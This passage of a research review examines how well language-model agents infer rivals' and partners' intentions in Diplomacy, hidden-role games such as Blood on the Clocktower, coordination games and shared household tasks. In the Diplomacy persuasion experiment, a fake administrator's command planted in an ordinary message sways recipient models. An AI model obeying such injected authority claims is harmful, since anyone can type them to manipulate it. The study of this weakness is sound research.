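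*Democratizing Diplomacy* describes a similar pattern in newer models. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Its score was the number of years it survived plus its supply centres, with a bonus for winning early. In games without negotiation, OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). With negotiation, its lead fell to 0.65 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.79). The other powers stayed unusually friendly to o3 even as its army grew, and the researchers suspect that good relations made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, o3 may have understood its neighbours well but chosen not to take their territory.

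Scores in these games also depend on skills unrelated to understanding other players. When Yao and colleagues tested models on a Diplomacy board, nearly all of them correctly identified where units stood and which regions were adjacent, but they did far worse at identifying which regions a power could attack and how much support it would need. In the other study, the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. A more aggressive prompt, which stated that holding still never wins, raised Devstral-Small's record as France from three wins in ten games to nine in ten. This gain was larger than most of the differences between models, although nothing in the prompt helped Devstral-Small understand its rivals.

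### What persuasion reveals about the persuaded

*Democratizing Diplomacy* also includes a narrower experiment that bears more directly on this question. The researchers froze a game at a point where every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to improve relations within a single phase of negotiation. They replayed that phase 20 times for each of six methods of persuasion, with Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, playing all the other powers. An attempt succeeded if another power stopped listing Turkey as an enemy.

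Lies and sincere apologies worked much more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. The sixth method was to put a fake administrator's command to obey Turkey in an ordinary message. It succeeded about as often as the best of the other methods and shifted the recipients' attitudes more than twice as much.

These attitudes are closer to an inference than a final score is, because they record what one player thinks of another. The experiment did not compare the new attitudes with what Turkey did next, so for most of the methods we can't tell whether the recipients were wrong to change their minds. A Turkey that apologized, for example, might have kept the peace. But the fake command should not have changed their opinion, because a Turkey planning an attack could type it as easily as a friendly one. The researchers warn that other models may be persuadable in different ways, and a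 small model's gullibility is weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from human games for eight tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and sharing information about third parties. All eight correlated with larger gains in supply centres over the year. Discussing concrete moves had the strongest correlation (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). Statistical models based on the tactics correctly predicted whether a player would gain centres about 61% of the time, against 50% for a simple baseline.

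It is uncertain whether the tactics help players win, because a player with good prospects and a willing ally has more moves to discuss and may use the tactics more for that reason. Li and colleagues partly address this by comparing winners with losers who held the same number of centres, and the winners still used more of the tactics. They also find that models negotiate in a different style from people, and that fine-tuning on human messages brings the styles closer. These findings all concern style, and a message can count as rapport-building whether or not its sender has understood the recipient. A model could therefore learn to write like a good human negotiator without learning to infer what other negotiators intend.

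### When opponents break the rules

In a hidden-role game, some players secretly belong to an opposing team, and the others have to work out which ones. *MINDGAMES* reports the largest trial so far, a competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference to which 76 teams submitted 944 agents. The agents played 29,571 games, of which 6,214 were Secret Mafia. In this six-player game, the mafia members know each other and choose a victim each night. By day, everyone discusses who the mafia might be and votes to eliminate a suspect.

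Even with that many games, the ranking doesn't show which agents are best at spotting liars, because a small group of agents made an unusually large number of invalid moves, and an agent could climb the table by staying within the rules while its opponents failed. A high place might therefore reflect good deduction, good lying or just reliable formatting. The organisers consider two of the other games easier to interpret. One is Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. The players can't talk, so over repeated rounds an agent has to infer the opponent's habits from past allocations alone. Even there, the ratings measure results, not how accurately an agent predicts its opponent. The best systems in the competition also relied repeatedly on explicit structure that their designers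 had built around the model, so a good result does not necessarily reflect the model's own ability.

The organisers have published the complete games, including what each player could see on each turn. Other researchers could use these records to build fixed-history tests by stopping a game of Secret Mafia partway through and asking a model who the mafia are.

### Blood on the Clocktower

The newest evidence comes from a harder hidden-role game, Blood on the Clocktower, and from much stronger models. In the game, a small evil team knows its own members and includes a Demon, who kills a player each night. The good players don't know who is on which team. Each of them has a role, usually with a power that yields or protects information, and each day all the players vote on whom to execute. The good team wins by executing the Demon before it kills them all. Good players must allow for false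 information, because evil players lie about their roles and some game mechanics mislead them.

Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ran 386 of these games, with copies of one model as the whole good team and copies of another as the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, came first. It stood about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model from February. Elo ratings convert a gap of d points into an expected share of wins:

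P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For d = 430 this gives 0.92, so Astra would win about 92 games in 100 against Opus 4.6. The two models are seven months apart. Blanco (2026), *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, a Spanish-language summary of the project, reports a larger gap of 580 points between Astra and GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model from March. With that gap, Astra would win 97% of games.

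Anyone who makes the general claim that language agents cannot handle hidden intentions has to explain improvement on this scale. Clocktower games last for many rounds of talk among players who are trying to mislead one another, and a team would find it hard to win 92% of them without forming a useful picture of the other players. But Elo measures only results, so it doesn't show how much of a model's success comes from detecting lies, telling better ones, coordinating well with its teammates or keeping track of the rules over a long game.

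### A deception built on a true accusation

One game shows how the evil side can win even when the good side checks its facts. GPT-6 Astra played evil, and Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, played good. Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role whose player receives clues about who is evil. One of the Demon's teammates was the Baron, whose power keeps helping the evil team after he dies. The Baron privately suggested that the Demon accuse him. He called himself "expendable", especially if the good team had an Undertaker, whose player learns the identity of executed players.

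The Demon made the accusation, and the good team executed the Baron. A real Undertaker then truthfully announced that the dead player had been evil. This convinced the good players that the Demon was an honest Investigator. According to Patel, the Demon became the most trusted player, killed the good players one by one and won.

The good team had its facts right but underestimated how willing an evil player might be to accuse a teammate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the accusation the good players gave a probability of 0.3 that the supposed Investigator, who was really the Demon, was evil. Suppose also that an honest Investigator's accusation would be right half the time. If the good players thought an evil player would accuse a teammate only one time in twenty, the products are 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 for evil and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for honest, so the probability of evil falls to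 about 0.04 once the accusation is confirmed. If they had thought a clever evil team would sacrifice a teammate four times in ten, the first product would be 0.12 and the probability would fall only to about 0.26.

The good players apparently hadn't asked whether the evil players would have wanted them to find this evidence. That takes second-order reasoning, about what the evil players believed the good players would conclude. The evil side did reason this way. In a private message before the accusation, the Baron predicted that an Undertaker might identify him and that this would make the Demon more credible. Both predictions came true. Private messages like this one are better evidence of theory of mind than a win, because the player makes the forecast before the event.

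In a second game Patel describes, Opus 5.5 played evil against Opus 4.6. The good players had correctly singled out the Demon. A member of the evil team, who would become the new Demon if the old one died, joined in accusing him. She added a condition that if the game did not end after his execution, the town should next execute the player claiming to be the Saint. That player really was the Saint, whose execution would give evil an immediate win, but agreed, confident that the Demon's execution would end the game.

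Again the good side accepted a test that could not separate the two explanations. The game would go on whether the executed player was innocent or was the Demon and had a successor. In her private reasoning, the successor noted that the town "wouldn't have any way to know". This possibility was not obscure, since Clocktower Radio, a separate project that has language models play the same game, counts 137 such successions in 1,560 games.

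Patel chose these games because they impressed him, so they show what the models can do but not how often they do it. The deceptions may also have been easier because the good players were copies of the same model. Copies probably share the same blind spots, so a lie that convinces one is likely to convince the rest. A good team made up of different models, or of people, might include one player who wonders whether the accusation was staged.

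### Detecting lies and telling them

To judge how well models read their rivals, it helps to separate the two sides. A good team wins mainly by working out who is hiding what, while an evil team wins by controlling what others believe. Clocktower Radio reports the two win rates separately, for models older than GPT-6 Astra. Each match pits two models against each other in mirrored games with eight players:

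| Model | Rating | Games won as good | Games won as evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1737 | 83% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1712 | 69% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1691 | 81% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1684 | 67% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 (low reasoning effort) | 1681 | 79% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1617 | 66% | 40% |
| All games | | 60% | 40% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro have almost the same overall rating, but they do well on different sides. Gemini is 21 points above the average for the good side and 5 points above the average for the evil side, while DeepSeek is 7 points above average as good and 23 points above as evil. Using the overall rating to measure how well models read their rivals would hide this difference.

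Even a model's win rate on the good team is an imperfect measure of inference. Good teams executed the Saint 71 times, which normally loses them the game at once, so these executions may account for up to 11% of evil's 629 wins. Some surely resulted from skilful frame-ups, but a good team could also execute the Saint because it forgot the rule or ignored the risk.

Blanco reports that, among the newest models, OpenAI's have an advantage in Patel's games when they play good, and are more sceptical of a single piece of evidence, but are nearly level with Anthropic's when they play evil. If that holds, it would be the most direct sign in these results that some models now detect hidden intentions better than others. It would also fit the first deception, in which a team of Anthropic models relied too heavily on one confirmed accusation, although the Astra team in that game was doing the deceiving.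 Blanco's claim also comes from a summary on a web-hosting company's blog.

The two projects do not fully agree, either. Blanco's figures imply that GPT-5.4 stood about 150 points below Opus 4.6 in Patel's ranking. On Clocktower Radio it stands 64 points above, and the site's margins of error for the two models, 53 and 70 points, are too small to explain the whole difference. Prompts, opponents and the amount of reasoning each model may do could all affect the results. Changing them might reorder models that are close together, but would probably not eliminate a gap of 430 points.

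Neither ranking has a human baseline, because only models played in the games. An Elo rating measures a player only relative to others in the same pool, so Astra's lead over Opus 4.6 doesn't show whether either plays better than an average person. Cicero played league games against people, but neither ranking includes such games. They can show only that models have improved quickly relative to earlier models.

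A direct test of inference would be fairly simple to add. At the end of each day, an experimenter could ask every good player how likely each other player is to be the Demon, then compute Brier scores after the game. Some of this might be possible with games already played, since according to Blanco the project's website has published 538 games with each player's full reasoning.

### Is it better to predict or to influence?

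A study that did score forecasts casts doubt on how much they matter. In *Communicate-Predict-Act*, Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026) had eight models, ranging from Mistral Small 24B to GPT-5, play 928 games in groups of two to five. In each round, the players exchanged private messages in pairs, privately predicted each other's next actions, and then acted at the same time. Depending on which of five types of game they were playing, they had to form a coalition and divide its gains, agree on one option from a list that each ranked differently, share a fishery without exhausting it, outlast each other in a shoot-out, or pick the highest number that nobody else had picked.

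The researchers calculated seven measures for each player in each match. "Theory of mind" was the accuracy of the player's predictions, and "transparency" was the accuracy of other players' predictions about that player. A language model judge scored influence, susceptibility to influence, planning and learning. The seventh measure, assertiveness, was how much a player's actions harmed the others. The researchers used a regression to estimate which of two players in the same match would score higher, based on the differences between their measures.

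It did so fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.75 when tested on models left out of the fitting, and 0.82 when each game had its own weights. Fixed ratings for each model reached only 0.67. Influence and transparency had the largest weights, followed by learning and assertiveness, with planning and theory of mind the smallest. Shoresh and colleagues suggest that a player may do better to talk, influence events and adapt than to overthink the situation. In support, they found that differences between models shrank considerably when nobody could communicate.

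If they are right, a model could become a stronger player without getting better at reading its rivals, and efforts to improve its predictions might be misdirected. There are several reasons not to draw such a broad conclusion from the result.

One lies in the definitions. Write a(A→B) for the accuracy with which A predicts B. In a two-player game, A's theory-of-mind score is a(A→B) and its transparency is a(B→A), while for B it is the other way round. The regression compares the players by subtraction:

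- difference in theory of mind: a(A→B) − a(B→A)
- difference in transparency: a(B→A) − a(A→B)

In two-player games, the gap between the players in transparency is always their gap in prediction accuracy with the sign reversed. "The more transparent player wins" and "the player who predicts less accurately wins" are therefore the same statement, and no regression can tell them apart. The same is true of influence and susceptibility to influence. Larger games separate the measures, though not completely, because in a five-player match one of the four predictions in each player's score is about the rival in the comparison. These larger games supply most of the comparisons, since a five-player match yields ten pairs and a two-player match yields only one.

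The measure of influence has a different weakness. The judge read the conversations together with the players' later reasoning and decisions, and rated how far each conversation had affected them. A player whose rivals ended up doing what it wanted would tend to get a high rating, and would also tend to win. Prediction accuracy has no such built-in link to the outcome. The influence ratings are also rough: on a scale from 0 to 3, a second judge gave exactly the same score 54% of the time and came within one point 81% of the time. Random error would normally weaken a measure's link with winning, so it does not explain why influence had the strongest link. A tendency shared by both judges to see influence wherever a player succeeded could explain it.

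Influence may also depend on prediction. The Baron who offered himself for execution changed what the good team believed, and a judge would rate that as decisive influence. He could do it only because he had foreseen how the good team would interpret his death. In a regression that includes both measures, this success counts toward influence, and prediction explains only what influence does not. That is a sensible way to forecast who will win, but it cannot show that a player could succeed without the prediction. The design could not show this either, because every player had to make predictions before acting.

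The results also depend on the choice of games. In all five, the players had symmetrical positions and no secret teams. When players have to agree on an option or all lose, being easy to predict helps, so it is unsurprising that transparency was valuable. In Clocktower, by contrast, a transparent Demon would be killed on the first day. Even within the study, the ranking of these skills varies by game: the regression fit better when each game had its own weights, and assertiveness helped in some games and hurt in others.

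Finally, average accuracy weights every prediction equally. A player who predicts nineteen routine moves but misses one betrayal is 95% accurate and may still lose the game. A handful of such moments decide hidden-role games. The good team that trusted the false Investigator could have predicted most of the votes and speeches that followed without getting any closer to finding the Demon.

The objection is strongest in open bargaining among players with roughly equal information, where a player who makes clear offers and adjusts to the replies may not need to predict anyone precisely. It is much weaker in games where a rival gains by hiding a plan. Models from late 2026 win these games far more often than earlier models did, but no one has yet published how accurately they judge who is lying to them at each stage of a game.

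## How well do language agents anticipate a partner?

A partner in a shared task usually has no reason to hide its goal, so an agent can mostly ignore the risk of deception. It still has to predict what the partner will do next, because partners rarely announce every step. For example, two people clearing a table both know the goal, but they may reach for the same plate or each leave the last glass to the other, because neither knows what the other will pick up.

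### Taking turns

Economists study a bare version of this problem in a game traditionally known as the Battle of the Sexes. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet, and they must choose at the same time without talking. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, used these payoffs, with the football fan's points first:

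| | Ballet fan chooses football | Ballet fan chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Football fan chooses football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Football fan chooses ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

When people play repeatedly, they often settle into taking turns. If they alternate perfectly for ten rounds, each player gets 10 points five times and 7 points five times, for a total of 85.

Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4, as the player who preferred football, with a simple program that alternated between the two options, starting with football. GPT-4 chose football every time. The two matched in only half the rounds, so GPT-4 earned 50 points and the program 35. GPT-4 stuck to its preferred option just as consistently when the researchers relabelled the options, changed their order or presented the game as a cooking competition.

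Always choosing football would make sense for a player who hadn't noticed the pattern. If the partner chooses football with probability p, football earns 10p on average and ballet earns 7(1 − p), so football is better whenever p is above 7/17, or about 0.41. A player who thought the partner was tossing a coin should therefore choose football every time. But GPT-4 could detect the pattern. When the researchers also asked it to predict the program's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it was shown the game as an outside observer. Insisting on football can also be a bargaining tactic against a partner who might give in, but this program would never change its pattern.

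The researchers then had GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. With this prompt, GPT-4 began alternating in round 5. If it stayed coordinated with the program from then on, it would have earned 20 points in the first four rounds and 51 in the last six, for a total of 71.

The prompt also helped with human partners. In an experiment with 195 people, those who played against the prompted GPT-4 matched its choice more often and scored higher than those who played against the ordinary version. They were also more likely to think they were playing with a person. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, the prompt did not significantly change people's scores.

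In the ordinary games, GPT-4 had to answer with a single token (a word or part of one), so it couldn't reason first. The prompt added both a reasoning step and a prediction, and the experiment doesn't show which helped. Many current models already reason before they answer, so they may need the prompt less.

Later models vary a lot in this game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination by the end of the repeated rounds and GPT-4o reached a moderate level, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Letting the players talk does not always help. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), messages consistently improved coordination in the Prisoner's Dilemma but tended to reduce it in the Battle of the Sexes, for which the researchers ran fewer games. Newer models are not reliably better partners either, since *Large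 language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences in cooperation between generations of models as well as between providers.

### What an instruction leaves out

Partners who do talk often leave things out. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, tested whether models could infer what was missing. A simulated person wants one of several gems on a grid, some of them behind locked doors. The agent sees the person walk part of the way and reads one instruction, then has to fetch keys or open doors. In one example, the person stops beside a red door and says, "Can you get the red key?" The gem behind that door is also behind a yellow one, so a helpful agent brings both keys.

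This is inverse planning that also uses words as evidence. The agent has to work out which gem a person would be after if they walked to that spot and made that request. Of the 20 scenarios, eight had clear instructions, six had incomplete ones and six had ambiguous ones, such as a request to open "the blue door there" when there were two blue doors.

Saad and colleagues gave the models one of two prompts. The shorter one explained the game and walked through two problems, which was essentially the information that 52 human participants received. The longer one contained seven worked examples with their reasoning, and a rule telling the model to infer the desired gem from the person's movement and words. The scores show how often each correctly identified the person's goal:

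| | Shorter prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |
| People | 80% | not tested |

Saad and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 can match people at this task, but the models did so only with help that the people did not have. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o led people by about one scenario out of 20. When the models had information similar to what people had, GPT-4o found the goal in 10 scenarios and DeepSeek-R1 in 12. The results suggest that these models could make the inference when shown how, but often didn't make it on their own.

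With the shorter prompt, models often took requests too literally. Asked to unlock a red door, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 often treated this as the whole job, although a blue door also stood between the person and the gem. The models also had to say whether each instruction was clear, and they were too quick to call instructions unclear. GPT-4o's scores imply that with the shorter prompt it labelled all 20 as unclear, including the eight clear ones, yet it often failed to work out what the unclear ones left out.

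### Housework with a silent partner

In the most detailed study of cooperation, *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026), the partners give each other no instructions. Two language agents attempt 1,000 household tasks in simulated homes, such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. One agent controls a robot and the other a simulated human. Both run the same model, so the study does not test how well a robot anticipates a real person.

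The robot has nine types of action, including exploring a room, picking up an object and putting it down. The human has these and five more: cleaning, filling, pouring, and switching appliances on and off. The agents know the layout of the house but have to find the objects, and they can't send each other messages. The researchers varied three things:

- Partner visible: while the agents are in the same room, each receives a short description of what the other is doing, such as "Picking apple_0", and learns of any objects the other can see at that moment.
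- Objects shared: while they are in the same room, the simulator combines what they know about where objects are and what state they are in, without marking who found out what.
- Prediction: each time an agent plans, it must state its partner's next action before choosing its own.

The researchers scored the predictions in two ways because the agents plan at different times, so one is usually partway through an action when the other makes its prediction. Suppose the human is walking to a table and will then put a cup on it. Under lenient scoring, both "go to the table" and "put the cup on the table" count as correct. Under strict scoring, only the second does, because the human is already doing the first.

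The percentages below show how often the agents named the right type of action. The first figure in each pair is for the robot predicting the human, and the second for the human predicting the robot:

| Model and scoring | Neither | Objects shared | Partner visible | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, lenient | 31.8 / 29.5 | 33.3 / 31.1 | 36.1 / 33.8 | 37.9 / 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, strict | 23.1 / 20.7 | 24.0 / 21.6 | 25.8 / 23.6 | 26.2 / 23.4 |
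| Llama-3.1-70B, lenient | 38.5 / 41.8 | 43.6 / 49.6 | 52.9 / 55.8 | 55.5 / 55.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, strict | 27.5 / 26.9 | 30.7 / 31.2 | 34.7 / 33.3 | 35.4 / 32.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lenient | 38.0 / 36.4 | 49.4 / 51.7 | 48.7 / 48.9 | 52.4 / 52.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, strict | 23.1 / 21.0 | 30.4 / 29.4 | 27.6 / 25.9 | 30.3 / 27.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, lenient | 27.9 / 31.2 | 37.1 / 42.6 | 43.8 / 48.4 | 49.0 / 54.7 |
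| DeepSeek V3.2, strict | 18.7 / 18.5 | 24.4 / 26.4 | 28.0 / 27.1 | 31.5 / 31.5 |

Strict scoring lowers accuracy by more than a third on average, so the models are often recognizing an action already under way when they seem to anticipate it. The best strict score is 35.4%. When the researchers told the two Llama models where every object was at all times, the best strict score rose only to 45.9%. None of the four models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so frontier models may do better.

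### The right verb and the wrong object

A useful prediction must include details, since knowing that a partner is about to pick something up doesn't tell an agent which object to leave alone. The chance of getting the whole action right is the product of two rates:

P(type and details right) = P(type right) × P(details right, given the right type)

When the larger Llama model controlled the robot and had both kinds of information, these rates were 55.5% and 61.4% under lenient scoring, so it got the whole action right 34% of the time.

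Information about the partner and the objects mostly helped the models predict the type of action. Averaged over the four models, having both kinds of information raised accuracy on the type by almost 15 points for each agent. Among predictions with the right type, accuracy on the main object or place rose by only 4.2 points for the robot and 1.0 for the human. The object or place is harder to guess in any case, because an average home in the study has about 56 pieces of furniture and 12 rooms.

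Gemini improved as much from shared objects as from seeing its partner, and under strict scoring it improved more from shared objects. The larger Llama model clearly benefited more from seeing its partner. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that Gemini relies on self-projection, predicting what its partner will do from what it would do in the partner's place. Once both agents know where the objects are, each can work out its own best move and assume the other would choose similarly.

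The study did not test this explanation directly. Its design favours self-projection if the explanation is right, because the partner is another copy of the same model. A person with different habits would be harder to predict this way. Pairing Gemini with a different model would be a simple test, since self-projection should then be less accurate.

Models that were good at completing tasks were not always good at predicting their partners. Without the prediction step or any extra information, DeepSeek completed the most tasks (82.3%), and the larger Llama model came third (76.0%). Yet the Llama model predicted best under lenient scoring when both kinds of information were available, while DeepSeek's robot predicted worst when neither was. Szlatincsán and colleagues conclude that strong task performance comes mainly from individual planning.

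However, DeepSeek's low score may be partly due to how predictions were scored. Once a partner has finished, the only prediction counted as correct is that it is done. With no extra information, DeepSeek's robot made 39% of its predictions after its partner had finished, compared with 18% for the smaller Llama model's robot. Since only 18.7% of all its predictions were correct under strict scoring, DeepSeek's robot must have missed at least about half of these cases. It could not see its partner, so it may not have known that the human had stopped. With both kinds of information and strict scoring, DeepSeek trailed the larger Llama model by only four points as the robot and one as the human.

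### When prediction gets in the way

Requiring agents to make a prediction lowered the share of household tasks they completed in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. The exception was the smaller Llama model with shared objects only, whose gain was within the margin of error. Each setting had only one run, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be chance.

Unnecessary rearranging fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, so duplicated work was not the main cause. Szlatincsán and colleagues think that agents left jobs undone because they wrongly expected their partner to do them. Suppose the team loses one unit of effort when both agents fetch the same plate, and the equivalent of five when neither does. If the partner will fetch the plate with probability p, the expected loss is p if the agent also goes and 5(1 − p) if it doesn't. The agent should leave the plate only if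 p is above 5/6, or about 0.83. The agents in the study named a single action without a probability, so they had no figure to compare with this threshold.

DeepSeek's results fit this explanation. As its robot's lenient accuracy rose from 27.9% to 49.0% across the four conditions, the loss from making predictions shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4. Gemini's results fit only loosely, and the Llama models' results did not fit. Requiring predictions also had the drawbacks of lengthening the prompt and making the prediction share a 250-token limit with the agent's reasoning and its own action.

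The agents coordinated better by reacting to what their partner was visibly doing than by guessing what it would do next. Without the prediction step, seeing the partner reduced DeepSeek's unnecessary rearranging from 38.2% to 28.1%, and sharing objects shortened its tasks by 23%. Reacting to visible actions is the same kind of simple rule that worked in the cooperative kitchen game described earlier.

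Predicting first helped GPT-4 take turns because it faced only two options and a partner with a fixed pattern, which it could already predict. The prompt made it act on a good forecast it had not been using. Predicting first hurt the housekeepers because they had to choose their prediction from many possible actions and were usually wrong, so they acted on bad forecasts.

This is also why the prompt is a precursor to training on predictions. It has the agent use the history to predict the partner's moves before acting, but it doesn't make those predictions more accurate. Training can improve their accuracy by using the partner's recorded moves as the correct answers.

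### Partners and rivals

Language agents sometimes overlook a partner's plan, as they do a rival's. In Blood on the Clocktower, the good players accepted a confirmed accusation without considering why an evil player might have wanted it confirmed. In the key-fetching game, models fetched what the person asked for without inferring its purpose. The person was not deceiving them, so deception is not the only source of difficulty.

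Working with a partner adds the problem of deciding who does what. A French player who correctly foresees a landing at Brest knows to guard it, but two housekeepers who each expect the other to fetch a plate may both stay put, making both forecasts wrong. Knowing the house better doesn't solve this. When the Llama agents knew where everything was, the smaller model's rate of unnecessary rearranging was still 94% of its best rate under limited information, and the larger model's was 86%. Szlatincsán and colleagues attribute this to both agents choosing the same object.

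Partners can avoid such clashes with a convention, such as taking turns, or by letting each other see who has started which job.

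## Does the failure lie in inferring intentions or in acting on them?

The housekeeping agents usually guessed wrong about their partner's next action. GPT-4, which kept choosing football, could predict its partner's next choice but did not use the prediction until a prompt made it predict first. An agent may therefore fail to infer a hidden state, such as an opponent's belief or plan, from the history it has seen, or it may infer that state but fail to use it. Researchers can distinguish these failures by giving an agent this state and seeing how much its choices improve, but only if they know the opponent's hidden state.

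### An opponent with known beliefs

Xie and colleagues used such opponents in their game of hide-and-seek. In each of a match's 50 rounds, both players choose one of two places at the same time. The seeker gains a point if they choose the same place and loses a point if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse. A player who tosses a coin every time averages zero against any opponent, so an agent with a clearly negative score would have done better to ignore its opponent and toss a coin.

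The opponents are six programs. Three follow simple habits: one favours a particular place, one learns which choices have worked, and one repeats a choice that won and switches after a loss. The other three try to predict the agent. ToM0 estimates from past rounds how likely the agent is to choose each place. ToM1 assumes the agent is a ToM0 player that is learning to predict it, and ToM2 allows for the agent being either a ToM0 or a ToM1 player. Before each round, the researchers can read off a predicting program's belief, which is the probability it assigns to the agent's next choice, as well as the probability of its own next choice. They can therefore score an agent's report of its opponent's belief directly.

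### Supplying the belief

The main information test used 54 decisions from six recorded matches. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 saw the history and one extra number, then forecast the opponent's next choice and chose its own action. The number was GPT-5.4's own estimate of the opponent's belief in one condition and the true belief in another. With the true belief, the mean squared error of the forecasts fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 52 of the 54 decisions (96.3%), up from 36 (66.7%) with its own estimate.

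A further condition gave GPT-5.4 beliefs taken from other matches. The true beliefs improved its expected score by 0.30 points per decision over these mismatched beliefs, and by 0.19 over its own estimates. Its own estimates were therefore worth about 0.11 points more than the mismatched beliefs, so it had recovered something useful from the history.

Using the true belief took little reasoning, though. An opponent who expects the agent on the left will go right when hiding and look left when seeking, so the agent should choose the right in both cases. As long as the opponent has no built-in preference for one side, the agent in either role can simply go where the opponent doesn't expect it. The test shows that GPT-5.4 can use a known belief to make a good choice when doing so takes one step of reasoning.

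### Inferring the belief

In a separate test on 24 matches, GPT-5.4 had to report the opponent's belief from the history alone. Its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always guessing 0.5. These errors correspond to typical misses (their square roots) of only about 0.16 for GPT-5.4 and 0.11 for the constant guess, so the opponents' beliefs rarely strayed far from 0.5. GPT-5.4's reports were poor as probabilities but could still lead to the right choice when they fell on the correct side of 0.5, as in the matching game described earlier.

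Requiring GPT-5.4 to state its belief did not reliably improve its forecasts of the opponent's choice either. The forecast error was 0.064 without a belief report and 0.059 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Separate tests suggest that GPT-5.4 had most trouble working out what kind of learner it was facing, though none of them isolates that step. When Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's exact rules and starting state, and let it carry its own results from round to round, it calculated accurately, and 52 of 54 forecasts came within 0.001 of the true probability. The histories also contained useful evidence. A predictor trained on other matches of the same kind was given the same rounds as GPT-5.4 and had a forecast error of 0.019, although it had the advantage of having learned what sort of opponents to expect.

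### Knowing the move and still losing

Riemer and colleagues found the opposite pattern in older models. In rock, paper, scissors, LLAMA-2 70B could predict an opponent that always made the same move, but it still played almost at random. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap".

The prompt that helped GPT-4 take turns did not close the gap between predicting and acting. Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, received its own predictions as input, and 92% of them were right. Acting on them would have left it 0.12 points a round short of perfect play, but it fell 0.64 points short.

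The researchers then removed the need for inference by telling Llama 3 70B what its opponent was about to play. It still fell 0.24 points a round short, or 0.15 when the prompt also stressed maximising its score. A simple learning program that knew neither the payoffs nor the opponent's next move fell only 0.08 short. When the researchers removed the record of past rounds from the prompt, Llama's shortfall rose to 1.28, worse than random play, even though it still knew the opponent's move and the payoffs. Removing the payoffs instead left it only 0.10 short. Riemer and colleagues infer that the model struggled to reason about payoffs. It may have been repeating whatever had won before, which would require no understanding of the opponent.

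One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which reasons at length before answering, showed the reverse gap. It fell only 0.07 points short against the fixed opponent, slightly better than the learning program. Yet when asked to predict that opponent's move, it was right only 64% of the time, and acting on those predictions would have lost it 0.54 points a round. Its stated predictions evidently did not guide its play. Asking an agent about its opponent can therefore lead us to underestimate, as well as overestimate, its ability to exploit that opponent.

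The same model did much worse against some partners that copied its previous move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it predicted such a partner correctly 89% of the time but scored 4.8 points a round less than the best play would have. Acting sensibly on its predictions would have reduced the shortfall to 0.9. Betrayal always scores higher within a single round, but a partner that copies moves will betray the player in the next. A player who reasons about one round at a time could predict the partner well and still do badly. This explanation of the model's shortfall is conjecture, but it shows why acting on a prediction can be harder here than in hide-and-seek.

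### Asking before persuading

An agent sometimes has to seek out the evidence it needs. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a persuasion game. A persuader has to convince a target to choose one of three policy proposals, each of which affects three things the target may care about, such as the safety of AI systems or the speed of their development. The target starts with five of the nine facts about these effects. It will switch to the persuader's proposal if it learns a particular two of the other four, but it will choose a different proposal if it learns all four. The target is a program that answers questions truthfully, volunteers no information and ignores rhetoric.

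When the persuaders could see what the target knew and valued, OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded in 78% of games and people in 22%. When they had to ask, people succeeded in 29%, which was 11 points more than o1-preview, whose result was not reliably above chance. The models asked about everything the target knew and valued in 0% to 23% of games, depending on the model, compared with about 40% for people. In its first message, o1-preview revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people.

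In a variant that made the model choose explicitly between asking and disclosing on each turn, o1-preview succeeded in 80% of 20 games, about as often as when it was shown the target's mental state. It could evidently ask questions and use the answers, and its main failure was that it seldom asked unprompted. GPT-4o and two Llama models asked more questions in the variants, in some cases in every game, but didn't win more often. They had trouble using the information, and succeeded at most 20% of the time even when they were shown the target's mental state.

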